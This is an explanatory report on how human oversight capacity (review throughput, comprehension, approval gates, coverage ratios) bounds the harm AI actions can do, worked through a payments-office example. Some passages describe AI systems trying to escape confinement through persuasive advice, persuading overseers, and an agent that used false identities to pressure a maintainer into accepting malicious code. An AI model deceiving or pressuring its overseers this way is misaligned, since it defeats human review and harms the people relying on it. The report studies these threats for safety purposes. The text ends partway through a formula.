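# How human oversight capacity limits the consequences of AI actions

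## Three ways an AI's output takes effect

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for EU institutions, defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one human operator who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene (*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, 2025). People can also examine a system before its release, but EDPS gives most weight to oversight of a running system, because a person can then still intervene before the output takes effect.

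How long a person has to do so depends on what lies between the output and the effect. A chatbot that recommends deleting a file has deleted nothing. An AI agent, meaning an AI model connected to software that it can operate, may delete the file as soon as it produces the command, and companies increasingly use AI in this second way. People are slow, and they understand only part of what passes through their hands, so it matters a good deal at which point they come in. (Whether their slowness also keeps harm small is a separate and disputed question.)

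### One payments office, three arrangements

Suppose a company uses an AI to prepare supplier payments of 5,000 euros each, and two clerks handle them. A clerk needs 4 minutes per payment to open the invoice, compare it with the order, check the bank details and finish the job, so the two together handle 30 payments an hour. They spend 6 hours a day on this, so 180 payments go out daily, worth 900,000 euros. One Monday morning the AI has 1,000 payments ready.

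Under **human execution**, the AI only advises or instructs, and a person carries out the action. The AI gives the clerks a list of 1,000 payments, and they type each one into the bank's website. By Monday evening they have sent 180, and they send the last one on the sixth working day. If the AI had prepared 10,000 payments over the weekend, the clerks would still have sent only 180 by Monday evening.

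An **approval gate** lets the AI carry out the action itself, but only after a person approves it. The AI logs in to the bank, fills in a payment and waits for a clerk to press a button. If the clerks still take 4 minutes per payment, most of which already went on checking, the office still sends 180 a day. But they no longer have to type each payment and can press the button in a moment, so only their own discipline keeps them checking for that long. Two clerks who gave each payment ten seconds would clear all thousand payments in under an hour and a half.

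With **direct actuation**, the AI's output changes software, accounts or machines without a person acting in between. The AI pays the suppliers, and the clerks read the record afterwards. If it sends one payment a second, all 1,000 payments, worth 5 million euros in total, go out in about 17 minutes. While a clerk spends her usual 4 minutes on the first payment, the AI sends another 240.

The AI performs equally well in all three cases, and only the clerks' position changes. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues more generally that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. To illustrate, it describes five versions of an agent that have the same model, tools and request (a report on the economic impact of generative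 AI in the United States) and differ only in what the user does.

Actual products mix the arrangements. Claude Code is a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it has an approval gate by default, asking before it runs a command or modifies a file. A single setting turns off all these requests, which leaves direct actuation. A user can also choose an arrangement for each kind of action. In Anthropic's example, someone always lets its model Claude read a calendar but wants to approve each invitation before Claude sends it. The arrangement therefore often has to be identified for a particular kind of action rather than for a whole system.

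How much a single approval covers also matters. In Claude Code's "Plan Mode", the user reviews and approves a whole plan before anything happens, and can still interrupt while the agent carries it out. The payments office could similarly let a clerk approve 200 payments with one click. The list would then have an approval gate, but the gate would exist in name only for any payment whose line the clerk didn't read.

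### In the loop and on the loop

Much of the writing on oversight uses the older terms "in the loop" and "on the loop". The loop is the process by which a machine reaches and acts on a decision. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites legal scholars who use "the loop" interchangeably with "algorithmic decisionmaking process". A person is **in the loop** when she must act before each step can happen. She is **on the loop** when the steps happen without her having to act, but she watches and can intervene.

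The debate over autonomous weapons did much to make these terms familiar. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) used them to classify robotic weapons. An in-the-loop weapon delivers force only on a human command, an on-the-loop weapon acts under an operator who can override it, and an out-of-the-loop weapon selects targets and delivers force with no human input. The United States government's directive on such weapons draws the boundary differently, since its term "autonomous weapon system" also includes human-supervised weapons, as Human Rights Watch (2013) noted in a review of the directive.

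That grouping makes sense because it reflects whether payments depend on the clerks being present. When both clerks are away, payments stop under human execution and at an approval gate, where the clerks are in the loop, but continue under direct actuation, where they are on the loop at best.

Some writers use these terms less strictly. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) applies "human-in-the-loop" to systems in which the AI drives the decisions and involves a person selectively, for instance when the risk is high. It uses "AI-in-the-loop" for systems in which a person decides and the AI helps. If the payments AI pays most suppliers on its own and refers only odd-looking invoices to a clerk, the office has a human in the loop in Cheng and Cheng's sense. In the stricter sense, the clerk is in the loop only for the odd-looking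 invoices, and she is on the loop for the rest if she is watching them.

Engineers have also drawn finer scales. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them back to Sheridan and Verplank, who set out ten levels of automation for the remote operation of undersea equipment. Feng and colleagues name their five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Unlike the clerk at an approval gate, their approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs a password or a signature for something consequential. The rest is direct actuation. Their observer can influence the agent only through activity logs and an emergency off-switch. At the cautious end, scales tend to blur the line between operating and confirming, which are different jobs for the clerks because confirming takes only a click. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial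 Intelligence* (2023), for example, describes a semi-autonomous application as one that cannot complete a task without "human operation/confirmation".

People also move between these positions as they grow used to a system. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which drew on millions of interactions with Claude Code and with Anthropic's models more widely, found that experienced users approved fewer individual steps than newcomers. They also interrupted more often when something seemed unusual, according to Digital Watch's summary, *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. In the older terms, these users had moved from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop".

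### Too little time, too little understanding

The **throughput limit** is the number of actions people can carry out or review in a given time. For the payments office, it is 180 a day at 4 minutes each. The **comprehension limit** is how well people can understand an action and foresee its effects in the time they have. The two are easy to confuse because both can lead a clerk to let through something she should have stopped.

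Suppose the AI has entered one invoice twice. Any clerk who looked at the second copy and found the first already paid would notice the error at once. But the second copy is number 700 in the queue, and under direct actuation it is paid within twelve minutes, long before the clerk has time to read it.

Now suppose another invoice is for a software licence, and paying it commits the company to five more years. The clerk spends her full 4 minutes on it and finds that the amount and bank details match the order. She has enough time to check the invoice, but she doesn't understand what paying it would commit the company to. Even 40 minutes wouldn't help, because the clause is in a contract she has never seen and might not understand if she had.

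A third clerk would raise the office's limit to 270 payments a day but wouldn't help with the licence. A lawyer might catch the licence, but the queue would grow if she read every contract. The two limits are related because extra time sometimes improves understanding. The clerk could use it to telephone the legal department, for example, though often extra time doesn't help.

EDPS describes both problems. It says that when self-driving cars meet conditions their designers did not foresee, the usefulness of human judgement depends on whether the operator has enough time to react. It also warns that operators of systems that handle highly specialised data may feel too poorly qualified to challenge the output. More time would not necessarily solve that problem. Both problems can occur together in a cockpit. Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX struggled to override an automatic system that pushed the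 nose down, in emergencies that ended in two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019. EDPS attributes their difficulty to limited transparency and inadequate training, which mainly affect comprehension, though more time would probably have helped too.

Feng and colleagues add that some information may be so complex that it "evades user comprehension", and a person who intervened would then introduce errors that the agent would have avoided alone. They give no actual case, but it is easy to imagine a clerk blocking a correct payment because she has misread the contract. Even so, they say that the risks of a fully autonomous agent may outweigh its benefits in most circumstances.

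### Wiener on criticism that comes too late

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who set out the study of control and communication in animals and machines in *Cybernetics*, saw most of this before AI agents existed. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the view that people can interfere with a machine, or change its policy, whenever they like because nothing comes out of it that people have not put in. He showed that machines can exceed what their programmers put in by citing checkers programs that could beat the person who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of learning. He also argued that people may be too slow to intervene before a machine's actions take effect.

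He conceded that, in principle, people will perhaps eventually understand the behaviour of any machine they can build. But they may not understand it before the machine has done its work, because machines are far faster than people over a limited range of tasks, even when they are no more intelligent. People can still criticise what the machine did, but if they understand it only long after it has finished, their criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". To ward off disaster, human understanding has to keep pace with the machine's performance.

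Wiener's examples include both a lack of time and a lack of understanding, although he did not draw the distinction in those words. A driver sees a wall and knows what it is, but the car may hit it before he can stop. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity has time to act, but unsaleable bottles bankrupt him before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener compared this second kind of failure to locomotor ataxia, a neurological condition in which a patient may have good muscles but cannot stand because he cannot sense his body's position. Likewise, the owner of a machine may have a working off-switch but not know when to use it until too late.

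Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher behind a well-known checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. In the passage that Today in Science History reproduces, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that any intentions it appears to have are its programmer's or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. That may be a fair answer to Wiener on originality, but it doesn't answer the argument about time, because a machine without a will can still act before anyone has checked what it is doing. If a programmer tells the payments AI to pay every invoice in a folder that includes last year's invoices, the AI can follow its instructions exactly and pay them all before a clerk has finished checking the first.

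Wiener's conclusion was conditional, and on one point fairly close to Samuel's. He wrote that if a machine's action is so "fast and irrevocable" that people lack the data to intervene before it is complete, they had better be quite sure beforehand that they have given the machine the purpose they really want. In the payments office, human execution does not meet this condition because each payment waits for a clerk, while direct actuation may well meet it, depending on whether the bank can get the money back. The payment also waits at an approval gate, but a clerk who does not know about the five-year clause is in much the same position as the owner of the bottle factory.

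### Comprehension, instruction and control

Wiener's owner has a working switch but no idea when to use it, so "control" seems too loose a word for everything people need. Sixty years later, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), a survey of research directions that might reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, separated three human abilities on which successful delegation to an AI system depends. *Comprehension* is the ability to understand how the system works and what it will do. *Instruction* is the ability to convey to the system what it should do. *Control* is the ability to keep or regain hold of a situation involving the system, especially when comprehension and instruction have failed. Critch and Krueger chose these human abilities partly so that their arguments would not depend on treating AI systems as agents, and partly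 to keep attention on the humans who are responsible for what they delegate.

In the payments office, comprehension includes knowing how the AI picks invoices and which ones it will pay next. The finance manager instructs the AI when she tells it to pay nothing before the due date. She exercises control when she has the bank revoke the AI's access.

Critch and Krueger argue that the plug is a very special channel because its purpose is to override whatever has come through the keyboard, mouse or microphone. This holds even if control is considered a form of instruction, so that pulling out the plug is an instruction to stop, carried out by the laws of physics. The difference matters in practice for the finance manager. If the AI has misread her rule about due dates, it may also misread her correction, but the bank's refusal does not depend on the AI reading anything.

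Comprehension in this sense differs slightly from the understanding the clerks need, because Critch and Krueger are concerned with the AI system, while a clerk is checking a single payment. A clerk can know all the relevant facts about an invoice without knowing why the AI put it on the list. The engineer who built the AI may know exactly why, but not whether the supplier ever delivered the goods.

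The clerk's refusal at an approval gate is harder to classify. It goes through the ordinary channel and concerns one payment, so it looks like instruction, but it can stop something the AI was about to do. Perhaps the most useful test is whether the refusal still works if the AI ignores it. If the bank's software holds the payment until a clerk approves it, her refusal works whatever the AI does, and she has control over that payment. If the AI has full access to the account and somebody has merely told it to ask first, she has given an instruction, and the gate works only if the AI complies.

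## Does having people carry out the actions limit the harm?

A finance manager might keep two clerks between the AI and the bank because she expects them to limit the damage that a faulty AI could do. Her reasoning has three premises:

1. The AI's output affects the company's money only through what the clerks do.
2. The clerks can carry out only so many payments in an hour.
3. They decline some of the payments that they can see to be harmful.

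She concludes that the company can lose only so much per hour, whatever the AI puts on its list. That doesn't quite follow, because none of the premises concerns the size of a payment. The gap is easier to see with the harm written as a product:

harm rate = k × q × h

Here k is the number of actions people can carry out per hour, q is the share of them they carry out, and h is the average harm per action. Suppose every payment on the list is wrong and the company never gets the money back. If the clerks make 30 payments an hour and refuse none, the company loses 30 × 1 × 5,000 = 150,000 euros an hour, or 900,000 in a six-hour day. If they refuse one in three, it loses 100,000 an hour. The clerks do limit the harm, because if the AI made the payments directly, at one a second, k would be 3,600 and the loss would be 18 million euros an hour.

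Having people carry out the actions limits k and may lower q, but it does not limit h. A clerk can send a wrong payment of 20 million euros in the same 4 minutes as any other payment. To lose as much through wrong 5,000-euro payments, the office would have to send nothing else for more than 22 working days.

The loss also depends on which payments the clerks refuse. Suppose one hour's list has 29 wrong payments of 5,000 euros and one of 20 million, and the clerks refuse one of the thirty. The company loses 145,000 euros if they refuse the large one and 20.14 million if they refuse a small one, though the share they carry out is 29/30 either way. The formula is therefore right only if h is the average over the payments that actually go out, and a company that counts only its refusals knows little about how much money they saved.

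A limit on the hourly loss doesn't limit the total either. If nobody notices the problem for 20 working days, even the small payments add up to 18 million euros. In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, a guide to analysing the risks of systems that contain AI, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) write that the likelihood of timely human intervention depends on four things: the delay between the AI's output and its effect, how observable the state of the system is, how often and how closely operators pay attention, and whether they can correct a problem once they find it. Slow clerks lengthen the delay, but this doesn't help the company if nobody compares the payments with the orders until the end of the quarter.

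### Oracles and tools

The premise that an AI affects the world only through people is older than AI agents. Researchers discussed it as "Oracle AI", a term that the online forum LessWrong credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom in its entry *Oracle AI*. An oracle only answers questions. *Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) considers whether this restriction would make an AI safe if it were far more intelligent than people. It concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

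An oracle can influence the world only through its user, so *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) suggests that researchers could ask it for help designing AI systems that do act independently. But the user is also the weakness in this arrangement, a problem that Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, described in 1993. According to *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016), he imagined an AI that could think millions of times faster than its captors and could therefore easily give them "helpful advice" that would incidentally set it free. The captors carry out every step themselves, at human speed, and would presumably refuse if they saw where the steps led.

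*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), which Armstrong later co-wrote, pessimistically assumes that the oracle has the goal of escaping and that at least one of its possible answers would eventually lead to its release. It presents two designs that should be safe even then. One oracle chooses its answer as if nobody would read it, so it gains nothing by swaying the reader. The other can pass on only a small amount of information, for instance by picking an answer from a short list.

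In the payments office, a short list would mean that the AI can only choose among invoices the purchasing department has already entered, so it couldn't propose a payment of 20 million euros unless somebody had entered one. That would cap h, which the clerks alone don't do. But the AI could no longer suggest anything its users hadn't thought of, and for many purposes such suggestions are the reason for asking it.

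Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought that people worried about such systems had neglected a simpler kind. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, his 2012 critique of a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, he distinguished "tool" AI from "agent" AI. His example of a tool, reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps. It is far better than he is at planning routes, but it has no "utility" that it seeks to maximise. It displays a route, and the driver decides whether to take it. A tool and an agent could run the same calculation to find the best action, but the agent would then perform that action, while the tool would only report it.

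Unlike Armstrong's escaping oracle, which uses its answers to reach a goal of its own, Karnofsky's tool has no such goal and so no reason to mislead anybody. If we could rely on AI systems to stay tools, Vinge's worry would largely disappear, and the remaining risk would be ordinary mistakes.

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, classed Karnofsky's tool as a "planning Oracle". He and the institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, held that tool AI has safety problems of its own. (Muehlhauser also granted that the institute had not previously dealt with the idea in clear argumentative writing.) One such problem is that most plans are far harder for people to check than a route. A driver knows roughly where she is going and will notice if the route ends in a lake. A plan for reorganising a company's suppliers may have hundreds of consequences, and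 any summary short enough to read has to leave most of them out. The tool may therefore omit the five-year clause in a licence without any intent to deceive.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, raised another difficulty in 2011, when he asked Karnofsky whether he agreed that extending a tool into a general AI was rather trivial. The last step in the program sketch they were discussing reports the best action found. A programmer could turn the program into an agent by changing that step to perform the action. Companies now use the same models both in chat windows and as agents, which supports Tallinn's point. Karnofsky's distinction is still useful, but it describes how someone has set up a system.

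### How often people fail or refuse

The premise that people decline harmful actions assumes that they don't want to do harm. Some users do, and Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that human misuse can cause severe harm through systems with little autonomy. A user who intends harm will not refuse on grounds of conscience, but she may lack the skill to do what the AI tells her, which lowers q.

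The best evidence on this comes from a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a set of biology tasks requiring skills that have both peaceful and harmful uses. Of the participants, 77 could use the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters, as well as the internet, while the other 76 could use only the internet. Four people (5.2%) in the group with models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet-only group.

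The comparison between the two groups is an imprecise measure of whether the models made novices more capable. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have done anything from cutting success to about a quarter to raising it more than two and a half times. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and with so few successes they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The models may well have helped somewhat, though. When the researchers pooled all five tasks afterwards, they estimated that models raised success on a typical task 1.42-fold (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), and the group with models had the higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked.

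For the argument about human execution, though, the low success rate in both groups matters at least as much as the difference between them. Seventy-three of the 77 people with models failed, even though they had eight weeks and advice from systems that outperform experts on written biology tests. Some of the advice was wrong, and Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer or decide what to ask next. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, probably because some manual skills are easier to learn by watching.

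It is uncertain how far this applies today. The models in the trial are more than a year old, and nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with models from 2026. A member of the trial team wrote in GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate real-world effects. Harm might also rise less than novices' skill does. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to be about twice as high if a future repeat of the trial found that models gave a fivefold advantage.

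Having people carry out the actions limits harm much less when the task needs no manual skill. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on biology problems that they could solve entirely at a computer, and those with models were about four times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9). The novices with models still did worse than the models alone, so some of the models' ability was lost even on these tasks. This protection hardly exists in the payments office, where anyone who can copy an account number can send money to the wrong supplier.

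An accident during testing gives some evidence that people do refuse harmful requests. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, set several models a cybersecurity challenge. It gave them open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes how an agent running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project. The agent created false identities and used them to press the project's maintainer, who decides what code goes in, to approve it. The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused.

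The maintainer was acting as an approval gate, since the agent had written and submitted the code itself and needed only permission. The case still shows that a person can withstand deliberate pressure from a capable agent, but a single refusal can't show how often people do. AISI wrote that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

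### One large action, or very many small ones

The simplest objection to the argument is that a single instruction can have enormous effects, as the 20-million-euro payment shows. A sentence of advice to a central bank may move more money than two clerks will handle in their lives. The best reply is that very large actions are rare and usually look large, so an organisation can spend more time on them. The payments office could require the finance manager's signature and a telephone call to the supplier for any payment above 100,000 euros, which would take perhaps an hour a week.

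That reply works when the size is visible. It fails for the software licence, because that invoice shows an ordinary amount. There the company needs a limit that doesn't depend on anybody recognising the danger. If the bank refuses every payment above 50,000 euros from the clerks' account, 30 wrong payments an hour can cost at most 1.5 million euros. But the bank's rule would limit each payment just as well if the AI used the account directly.

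Williams and Yampolskiy set the upper limit on possible harm at the most damage someone could do by maliciously using whatever the AI controls. This is close to what this report calls **reach**, the most damage that could be done through the systems an AI can change. (Under human execution, these are the systems that the person following the advice can change.) They admit that this damage is hard to estimate. For a nuclear plant's cooling system, one analyst might assume the backup works and estimate a lost day of production, while another might ask what happens if both the backup and the containment fail. They put the maximum damage from a robot vacuum cleaner's movements at a few hundred dollars. Before they had finished the paper, a similar robot got tangled in the hair of someone asleep on the floor, and paramedics had to free the person.

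Many small actions can also add up to large harm. The clerks' limit of 30 payments an hour applies to one office, but a popular AI system advises many offices and households at once. Its k is the number of people following its advice multiplied by the number of actions each of them takes, and hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week. Suppose that 100 million people consult one chatbot in a week, that it gives one in a thousand of them the same bad financial tip, and that half of those act on it once and lose 200 euros each. Together they lose 10 million euros.

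These people do decide separately, so a mistake that gets past one may not get past another. Anyone who spots it can warn the rest, and the company can then correct the advice for everybody. This is an advantage over a single official whose mistaken decision binds the whole country. But the advantage weakens when everyone asks the same model, because they all receive the same mistake. Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar point about institutions, whose failures may become correlated when they depend on shared models. Each person also sees only her own loss of 200 euros, which people tend to put down to bad luck. Somebody has to look at all the cases together, which the clerk or the householder cannot do.

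### When the AI argues for the action

So far the clerk has had only a list to go on, but an AI can also argue with her. A persuasive one may raise q by talking her out of refusals she would otherwise have made. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* mentions early, informal experiments in which one person played a confined oracle and another played its supervisor. The oracle player talked the supervisor into releasing it surprisingly often. However, both players were human, and the experiments were not controlled studies.

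Much better evidence comes from four experiments, with 18,978 conversations, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something non-political. The human persuaders included members of the public, the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, 56 elite debaters (four of them world champions) and 19 professional canvassers. Most competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

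The AI's conversations moved opinions by 8.2 percentage points more than those of ordinary people, 5.6 more than those of the tournament's best, 5.9 more than the canvassers' and 4.6 more than the debaters'. In the fourth experiment, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by less than 7 pence.

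The most likely explanation is speed. The AI wrote replies averaging 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. A typical AI conversation lasted around 14 minutes and contained about 37 checkable claims, or one roughly every 23 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message lengths and typing speeds, it made about 12 claims per conversation and did no better than debaters with extra coaching. This suggests that a company could reduce the pressure on its clerks by keeping the AI's messages short and slow, though the AI would still be as persuasive as a champion debater.

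Participants were also poor at judging whether what they were told was accurate. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with whether they felt that their partner had lied or made things up, and inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones.

Defenders of human execution can fairly point out that these participants had no duty to check anything and little to lose. Changing one's mind about a policy or giving away part of a £1 bonus is much less serious than paying 20 million euros to an unknown account. A clerk can also check an invoice against an order, while an opinion on immigration has no such record to check against. The maintainer in AISI's case had a job to do and did it under pressure. None of the experiments tested people whose job was to refuse improper requests, so they don't measure how often clerks would make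 mistakes.

The AI's persuasive effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants again 5 to 10 months later. This is somewhat reassuring in politics, where people have time to reconsider before they vote. But it matters little in the payments office, because a clerk only has to stay convinced until she sends the money.

### Following instructions without understanding them

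The premise about refusals covers only harm that people can recognise, and people regularly carry out instructions whose purpose they don't know. An AI doesn't need to persuade a clerk who sees nothing wrong with a payment, so for payments like the software licence, q is close to 1 however conscientious the clerk is.

The strongest reply is that people who don't understand an instruction often carry it out badly, which limits what an AI can achieve through them. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026) measured this in a harmless setting, with people acting on requests written by AI models. People with reference information about the task succeeded in 207 of 280 trials (73.9%), compared with 161 of 280 (57.5%) for people without it. The laboratory novices in Hong and colleagues' trial failed far more often, but their task was also much harder.

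But even without the reference information, people succeeded more often than not, and failure protects others only if the harm requires success. Someone who follows an instruction to mix two cleaning products may be injured because she doesn't know what they do together. Ignorance gives the most protection when a harmful plan needs many skilled steps, and almost none when it needs one easy step. A company that makes its approval button as convenient as possible weakens this protection by making its clerks' step easier.

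### Advice that keeps running

Suppose the finance manager asks the AI to write a small program that pays every invoice under 1,000 euros overnight. She reads it, finds it sensible and installs it herself. Installing it is human execution, but from the next night on, the program pays suppliers while everybody is asleep. If it wrongly pays 500 invoices of 800 euros each, the company has lost 400,000 euros by morning. The clerks' limit of 30 payments an hour does not reduce this loss, because the program makes the payments instead of the clerks.

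Written policy can have a similar effect even when people still do the work. Suppose the AI suggests that clerks needn't check suppliers the company has paid before, and the manager adopts the suggestion. The clerks may then process a payment in one minute instead of four. If so, k rises from 30 to 120 an hour, and q rises too, because the clerks no longer look for the things that would make them refuse.

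One can defend the original argument by counting the installation of the program as a single action with a large h. The company installs it once, so a programmer can study it for a whole day, far longer than anyone will spend on a single invoice. This defense seems right, and reviewing a program before it runs is probably the best use of a reviewer's day, but the programmer has to foresee how the program will treat invoices that don't exist yet. Williams and Yampolskiy observe that it may not even be clear where an AI's effects take place. In a chemical plant, one could point to the electrical signal, the valve, the flow of liquid or the reaction further down the pipe, and each has different consequences.

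The code the maintainer rejected was this lasting kind of advice. If it had been added to the project, other people's computers could have run it many times without anyone reading it again.

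## How much AI output people can review

A programmer can spend a whole day on the overnight payment program because there is only one program to read. Most reviewers face a steady stream of items, and the day may not be long enough for all of them. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a proposal for protecting patent offices, courts and journals from a flood of AI-assisted submissions, puts the condition for proper review in one line:

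V × L ≤ C

The **coverage ratio** is C / (V × L), where V is the number of outputs that need review in a period, L is the reviewer time each one needs at the depth the institution requires, and C is the **review capacity**, the reviewer time available for this review in that period. If the ratio is below 1, reviewers cannot give every output the time it needs.

The two clerks in the payments office each work 6 hours a day, so C is 720 minutes. If the AI proposes 600 payments a day and each takes 4 minutes to review, V × L is 2,400 minutes. The coverage ratio is 720 / 2,400, or 30%, so the clerks can review 180 of the 600 payments.

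### Fewer reviews or shallower ones

The clerks can either check 180 payments properly each day and leave 420 unread, or spread their 720 minutes over all 600 and give each one 72 seconds. If each payment needs approval before it goes out, the 420 could wait, but after 20 working days the queue would hold 8,400 payments, more than nine weeks' work. Suppliers would complain long before that, and the clerks would probably start rushing their checks.

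Which of the two is better depends on how easy the errors are to spot. Suppose that one proposal in a hundred is wrong and that a full check catches nine wrong payments in ten. A day's 600 payments then include six wrong ones. If the clerks fully check 180 payments chosen at random, they catch 1.62 of the six on average, or 27%. (They could do better by choosing which 180 to read.) The 72-second check is better if it catches more than 27% of the wrong payments. It seems likely to do so when the error is wrong bank details on an invoice. It won't when the error is like the five-year software licence, which the clerk missed even with her full 4 minutes.

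Naito points out that institutions observe only the errors their reviewers detect. When the AI proposed 180 payments a day, 1.8 were wrong on average, and the clerks caught 1.62 and missed 0.18. If the AI now proposes 600 a day and the clerks check 180 and let the rest go through, they still catch 1.62 but miss 4.38. A manager who counts only the errors caught will notice no change, although the clerks now miss 24 times as many.

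Studies of patent offices provide some evidence that people review worse when they have less time. Naito cites a study of patent examiners who were allotted fewer hours per application after a promotion. They then searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid. Promotion may change other things too, such as an examiner's confidence, so the lost hours may not explain the whole decline. Overload can also delay review. In another study he cites, of more than 200,000 applications to the European Patent Office, examination took longer when the office had more work on hand at the time of filing.

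### Why extra reviewers fall behind

An office with a coverage ratio above 1 may not keep it there. Naito assumes that the load, V × L, grows by a fixed percentage g each year, while hiring and training add the same amount of capacity each year, a fraction a of the original. If capacity starts at s times the load, the load catches up after t years, when

(1 + g)^t = s × (1 + a × t)

Taking logarithms of both sides shows why this must happen:

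t × ln(1 + g) = ln(s) + ln(1 + a × t)

The left side is a straight line that starts at zero. The right side starts higher, because s is greater than 1, but it flattens as t grows. The line therefore crosses the curve exactly once.

Suppose the payments office starts with 90 proposals a day, half of what the clerks can check, so s is 2. If the load grows by 30% a year and the company hires nobody, the clerks reach their limit after ln(2) / ln(1.3), or 2.6 years. If the company instead adds half a clerk's hours every year, the clerks reach their limit after about 6.2 years.

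By the same logarithmic calculation, a single large effort achieves little while the load keeps growing. If the load grows 30% a year, doubling a fixed review capacity delays the point where the load exceeds it by 2.6 years, however large the office is, and permanently cutting the load by 95% delays it by 11.4 years. If the load doubles every four months, the delays are four months and about 17 months.

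Slowing the growth helps more in the long run than hiring does. If the manager cuts growth from 30% to 15%, her two clerks can keep up for 5.0 years instead of 2.6. Hiring two more clerks instead would have given her slightly longer, 5.3 years. But after ten years at 30% growth, the office would receive about 1,240 proposals a day and need 14 clerks, while at 15% it would receive about 364 and need four. Slower growth also makes later hiring more effective, because each doubling of the staff then adds five years. If the load stops growing, two clerks are enough indefinitely. Hiring alone can keep up only if the number of reviewers grows by the same percentage as the load each year.

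A limit on the number of proposals lowers V but not necessarily L. If the AI may submit only 180 payments a day, it could put five invoices into each, and the clerks would be overloaded again. Similarly, after the European Patent Office introduced extra fees in 2008 for applications with many claims (the numbered statements of what a patent protects), applicants filed fewer claims but kept the protection just as broad.

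### A firm that controls its own agents

Naito calls the constraint an "uncalibrated hypothesis" because nobody has fitted it to an institution's records. In his simulation, an institution that relies only on hiring and training typically becomes overloaded in the fifth year. But this result follows from the ranges he chose, which include volume growth of 10% to 27% a year, and he has no direct evidence on how fast L is growing. The inequality is little more than arithmetic and would be hard to dispute if everybody agreed on the numbers, but it is difficult to decide how many minutes an adequate review takes and to predict the load.

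Naito also built the model for institutions that anyone can send work to, such as a patent office, which cannot stop applicants from using AI to write more applications. He excludes a hospital whose own staff use AI to help with diagnosis, because the amount of work there depends on a caseload that the hospital controls. The payments office looks more like the hospital, since the number of genuine invoices depends on how much the company buys, not on how fast AI can fill in forms.

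*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, uses the term "singular governance" for a system in which one organisation governs every agent. Such an organisation can tell its agents to produce less, but it may not want to, because it probably adopted them to produce more. Reid and colleagues still list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures that concern them. The comparison between output and review capacity therefore applies within a firm too, but output will grow endlessly there only if managers keep choosing to increase it.

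### How many machines one person can supervise

Robotics researchers met a version of this problem two decades ago, when they wanted one person to operate several robots at once. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, called the number that one person can operate effectively the **fan-out**. It depends on how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level (the neglect time, NT) and on how long each interaction takes (IT):

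fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT

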